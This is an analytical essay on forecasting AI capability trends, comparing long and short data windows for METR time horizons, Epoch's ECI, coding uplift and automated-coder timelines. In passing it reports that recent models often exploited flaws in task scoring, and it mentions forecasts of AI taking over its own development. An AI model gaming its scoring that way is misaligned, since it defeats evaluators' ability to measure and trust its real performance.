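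To test how firm the ranking was, Epoch AI left out one observation at a time. For daily data, it left out a continuous tenth of the record instead. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner in one trial is enough. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

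The backtest compares curve shapes but not window lengths. Every fit to a given measure starts on the same date, so the results can't show whether a line fitted to data since 2024 would have predicted better than one fitted to data since 2022. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models does leave out older models, which is similar to choosing a later start date. To compare windows directly, an analyst would have to repeat the backtest with different start dates and score every version on the same later models.

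The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. The ECI backtest starts in June 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so a forecaster at that point couldn't have fitted a line to reasoning models or known that the distinction would matter. The good results for the separate lines can only come from later cut-off dates. These results support using separate lines now, but they don't show that anyone could have chosen them before the break.

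There are also few independent tests. Less than two years passed between the first ECI cut-off and the report, so there are only three separate six-month periods. Forecasts from neighbouring cut-off dates share most of their data and many of the same later scores, so one surprising model affects many of the errors. Farmer and Lafond handled the same overlap by simulating their whole procedure many times. Epoch AI's leave-one-out check doesn't do this.

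A six-month test may also be a poor measure of how accurate a forecast will be several years ahead. Forecasts that rise by 8 and 15 points a year are only 3.5 points apart after six months, and two accelerating curves can be much closer. After three years, the first two forecasts are 21 points apart.

### Three forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6

Extending Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes at METR's growth rates since 2019, 2023 and 2024 gives forecasts of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of 12 hours is closest to the forecast from the shortest window, but all three forecasts are well inside the estimate's interval.

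This result is therefore weak evidence about which window is better. If we treat the interval of 5 to 66 hours as a rough guide to measurement error, a result of 12 hours is about 1.9 times as likely under the rate since 2024 as under the rate since 2019. For someone who considered the two rates equally likely, this raises the probability of the faster rate from 50% to about 65%. Allowing for the error in Opus 4.5's own horizon lowers this to about 58%, and scatter between models would lower it further.

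The starting point also predates METR's March correction, while the 12-hour figure came after it. Starting instead from the 293 minutes Lewis gives for Opus 4.5 lowers the three predictions to 6.3, 7.2 and 8.6 hours, which are even further below 12 hours.

The way METR converts task results into a horizon could change which forecast comes closest. METR compared alternative curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. The curve that predicted best assumes that success falls equally steeply for every model as tasks get longer. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, and the forecast based on the rate since 2023 is closest to that. A full comparison would also need to re-estimate Opus 4.5 and the growth rates with the same curve.

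For April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was announced, the three rates predict time horizons of 8.6, 10.9 and 15.2 hours. METR estimated the model's horizon at at least 16 hours. This is the second result above all three forecasts, which adds some support for the faster rate. But the two results are not independent, because both depend on the same few long tasks. If METR has overestimated the length of those tasks, both horizon estimates are too high.

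Forecasts further ahead are easier to tell apart. For a year after Opus 4.5, the rate since 2019 predicts a horizon of about 19 hours and the rate since 2024 predicts about 93 hours, a difference much larger than METR's typical measurement error. Both horizons are beyond the 16 hours that TH1.1 can measure reliably, so testing these forecasts would require longer tasks. METR would also have to use those tasks to re-estimate the horizons of the older models that the forecasts start from.

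## What reasons do forecasters give for trusting a long or a short record?

Backtests can't yet show whether a long or a short window gives better forecasts of AI progress, so forecasters also rely on arguments about how the field works. Some say that AI development changed so much around 2024 that older models are a poor guide. Others trust the long record because a faster rate over a year or two may not last. A third group asks what drives progress and how long each cause will continue.

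### The case for the recent record

When METR announced its trend in March 2025, it saw reasons to think that recent trends would predict future performance better than those from before 2024. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data moved its forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

One possible reason to trust a short record is that the AI industry changed. In a reply to Kwa in *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*, Thane Ruthenis argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't belong to the same pattern as later models because ChatGPT transformed the industry. Leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave a doubling time of about 130 days.

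Later models also followed the faster trend. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* says that the trend since 2024 was at first based on only six models. With the 2025 models included, the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Anyone who proposed the 2024 start in March 2025 could not have chosen it to fit models released later, so those models' results are better evidence for the faster trend than a fit to a window chosen afterwards. The post acknowledges that the speed-up could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, and it plots a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

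In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Daniel Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Eli Lifland). It gave three reasons: METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, new models had continued the fast growth since 2024, and the forecasters had analysed the existing data further.

The change in tasks alone might explain most of this revision. The old estimate of 5.5 months is about 167 days, close to the 165 days that METR's old suite gives for models since 2023. The new estimates are 122 and 137 days, on either side of the new suite's 131. Both are longer than the 89 days that a 2024 start gives.

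Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at his new rate. The curve's shape can matter even more. According to METR's January note on the measure's limits, changing how quickly doublings speed up in the group's model can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050.

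### The case for the long record

A long record covers more doublings, so an error in measuring any one model matters less. Kwa wrote in 2025 that time horizons are very noisy and show a pattern only because METR measured them over many years and orders of magnitude. METR says GPT-2's true horizon could be 0.5 or 3 seconds without much changing the slope over the whole record.

A long record also leaves less room to choose a start date that suits one's argument. Analysts have fitted METR's data from 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and someone who wants to show fast growth can pick among these dates. Even using all the data involves some choice about where to start. Scott Alexander concedes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people date the current era of AI from 2019 somewhat arbitrarily.

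A final reason to trust the long record is that it already includes the inventions that kept progress going. Some critics expect long tasks to need more memory and computing power than current designs can supply. Kwa replies that people don't need 100 times as much computation for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, so the limit can't be fundamental. If AI does need a new design, he thinks companies could find one as part of normal progress. He also cites a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 innovations cut the training time 15-fold. Many small improvements can produce smooth growth even if the gains from each soon run out. But this is a reason to expect the old rate of progress only if improvements keep arriving at the old pace, and that pace may have changed because companies now spend far more on AI than in 2019.

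### Do realistic tasks follow the slower rate?

The short and long records may each predict progress well, but on different tasks. In April 2025 Kwa guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, while ability on more realistic tasks would follow the long-run doubling time of seven months. Reinforcement learning could explain the difference because, as Newsroom America notes, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

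Kwa's reasons were informal:

- In his daily work, he saw a growing gap between how well models did on well-defined tasks and how well they handled METR's own code.
- Most other fields were improving more slowly than one doubling every four months.
- Recent models often exploited flaws in the scoring, which suggested that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that is useless for real work.

He expected the pattern to break at some point, for instance when companies got better at applying reinforcement learning to realistic tasks or when its returns diminished.

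It is unclear whether Kwa still holds this view. In METR's January 2026 note, he calls the slope of the long-run trend (one doubling every six to seven months) one of the most important numbers to estimate, but he neither repeats nor withdraws his guess about realistic tasks. For a planning exercise in March, Kwa (2026) imagined AI systems with a 200-hour horizon that were "staggeringly good" at verifiable tasks and decent at messy ones. He gave them roughly the same balance of strengths as early 2026 models.

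Under his 2025 guess, that balance should have shifted. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, or 14 months at 3.5 months each. On realistic tasks there would be only two doublings in that time, so the gap would grow fourfold. But a game needs simple assumptions, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether he changed his mind.

Most of the evidence concerns the size of the gap rather than its growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed software tasks that would take people months to years. But Naam reports that models handle real work tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as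 long for OpenAI.

At Kwa's two rates, the gap would have grown about 6.6-fold between April 2025 and November 2026, so it would have had to start at fivefold to reach 33-fold. That is plausible, since Kwa had earlier speculated that horizons on most other software tasks differ from METR's by a constant factor of up to about ten. But a constant 33-fold gap, with equal growth on both kinds of task, would give the same figures. OpenAI's slow growth from June to October is more direct evidence for two rates, but it covers only four months.

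### What would each cause do to the slope?

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) thinks that extrapolation often predicts the rate of progress well on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do yet, he recommends reasoning from first principles instead. His example is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table contains none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming and mathematics.

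Erdil starts from the human brain instead. He argues that developers already have enough computing power to match a brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes the computation needed to find one is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude between what developers have already spent, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ for evolution. A 1,000-fold increase by 2030 would cover three of these 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers have options that evolution lacked. The method needs no data window, but its answer depends largely on the assumed range.

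METR's tasks are ones that AI can already do to some extent, so Erdil's argument doesn't settle which window suits them. There, a forecaster can ask how each cause affects the slope. The AI Futures Project's model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes, assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adds the same number of ECI points. Better software adds more points each year:

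ECI points per year = k · c + s

Here c is the growth of training compute in factors of ten per year, k is the number of points each factor of ten adds, and s is the contribution of software. The group puts the current total at 15 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and software each contribute half.

If compute growth halved, the slope would fall to about 11 points a year, and forecasts from both long and short records would be too high. Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 on. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data for the 12 months after its review of Anthropic, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Ord and METR could both be right if the slowdown starts in late 2027 or later.

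**Reinforcement learning.** Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If the rapid expansion caused the acceleration in AI capabilities, the most capable models would keep their gains, but progress would return to its earlier rate. A forecaster should then project the long-run rate forward from the latest score.

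An early check by Kwa suggests that reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the gains since 2023. He recalculated the horizons, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. He reasoned that if the gains had come only from reinforcement learning, horizons on this measure should have improved barely half as much as on the usual one. They improved almost as fast. He suggests that o1 may have had a better base model than GPT-4, or that reinforcement learning may create new abilities.

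**AI-assisted research.** If AI speeds up research, s rises as models improve, and even the most recent window gives a rate that is too low. In the example above, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast for the total slope to be 1.7 times as steep.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and was sure that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the faster pace will last only as long as companies can keep increasing those inputs so quickly.

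The conclusion can also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave time horizons less weight in its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and also uses revenue. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

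months to go = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028.

The doubling time comes from an even shorter record than METR's. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters then adjusted this figure using the long record. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, they treated it as if it had come out later, when the trend would have reached its score. This stretches the seven months to about 12 and the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

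The formula predicts the Automated Coder around November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in spring 2027 if it is two months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because of other researchers' views. In informal polls that October, Anthropic employees estimated speed-ups of as much as 12 times, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic led to a larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

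The acceleration that prompted the revision is measured by comparing about a year of progress with the previous 19 months, which METR warned may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress were 20% higher than its rate in those 19 months, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to 1.6 times.

### Can Lindy's law replace knowledge of the causes?

Alexander prefers forecasts based on the causes of a trend. For people who know nothing about them, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a process lasts on average about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random point in its life. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

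P = t / (a + t)

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within the next two.

"On average" must mean the median here. Half of all seven-year-old trends would last at least another seven years, but a few would last so long that the mean is infinite. If the mean remaining life were seven years instead, a distribution of the same family (the Pareto) would give a seven-year-old trend a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of ending within two years.

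The answer also depends on when the trend began. The ages in the last two rows are for December 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, Epoch AI's break in the ECI | 2.7 years | 43% |
| October 2025, start of Anthropic's faster growth | 1.2 years | 63% |

Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, so anyone who accepts a break in 2024 should use the second row. Lindy's law therefore can't settle the dispute over the start date. It also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. If growth did speed up in 2024, the trend since 2019 ended in acceleration.

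### How forecasts have fared so far

In April 2025 Kwa calculated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months from o3's roughly 1.5 hours, they would reach 16 hours within a year. Doubling every seven months would have given about 5 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was at least 16 hours. METR had changed its tasks, but even if this lengthened the estimate by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the estimate without the change would still be over 10 hours. This year-long test favours the recent rate more clearly than forecasts over a few months can, although it depends on one model near the limit of what METR could measure.

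In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reviews her January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The forecast gave more weight to the long record and was soon in doubt. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 to allow for faster recent growth. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

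After Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February, Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours. The change is roughly equivalent to switching to a shorter data window. Starting from the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's rates since 2019, 2023 and 2024 imply about 20, 41 and 112 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's original 80th percentile was 40 hours, close to what the rate since 2023 implies, so her range excluded the 112 hours implied by the rate since 2024. Her revision relied on the very uncertain 12-hour estimate, but also on the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

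A panel of experts also appears to have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert forecasts, reported a median of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes when METR added it to its tracker on 8 May. The median will be right only if the record rises by no more than about 10% by the end of the year. Even at METR's rate since 2019, counting from the model's announcement, the record would reach about 8 hours by then. We can't tell from the median which window the panel's members had in mind, and a single large jump could have made forecasts based on either window too low.

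Forecasts of very fast progress have missed too. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. In April 2026 the project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.
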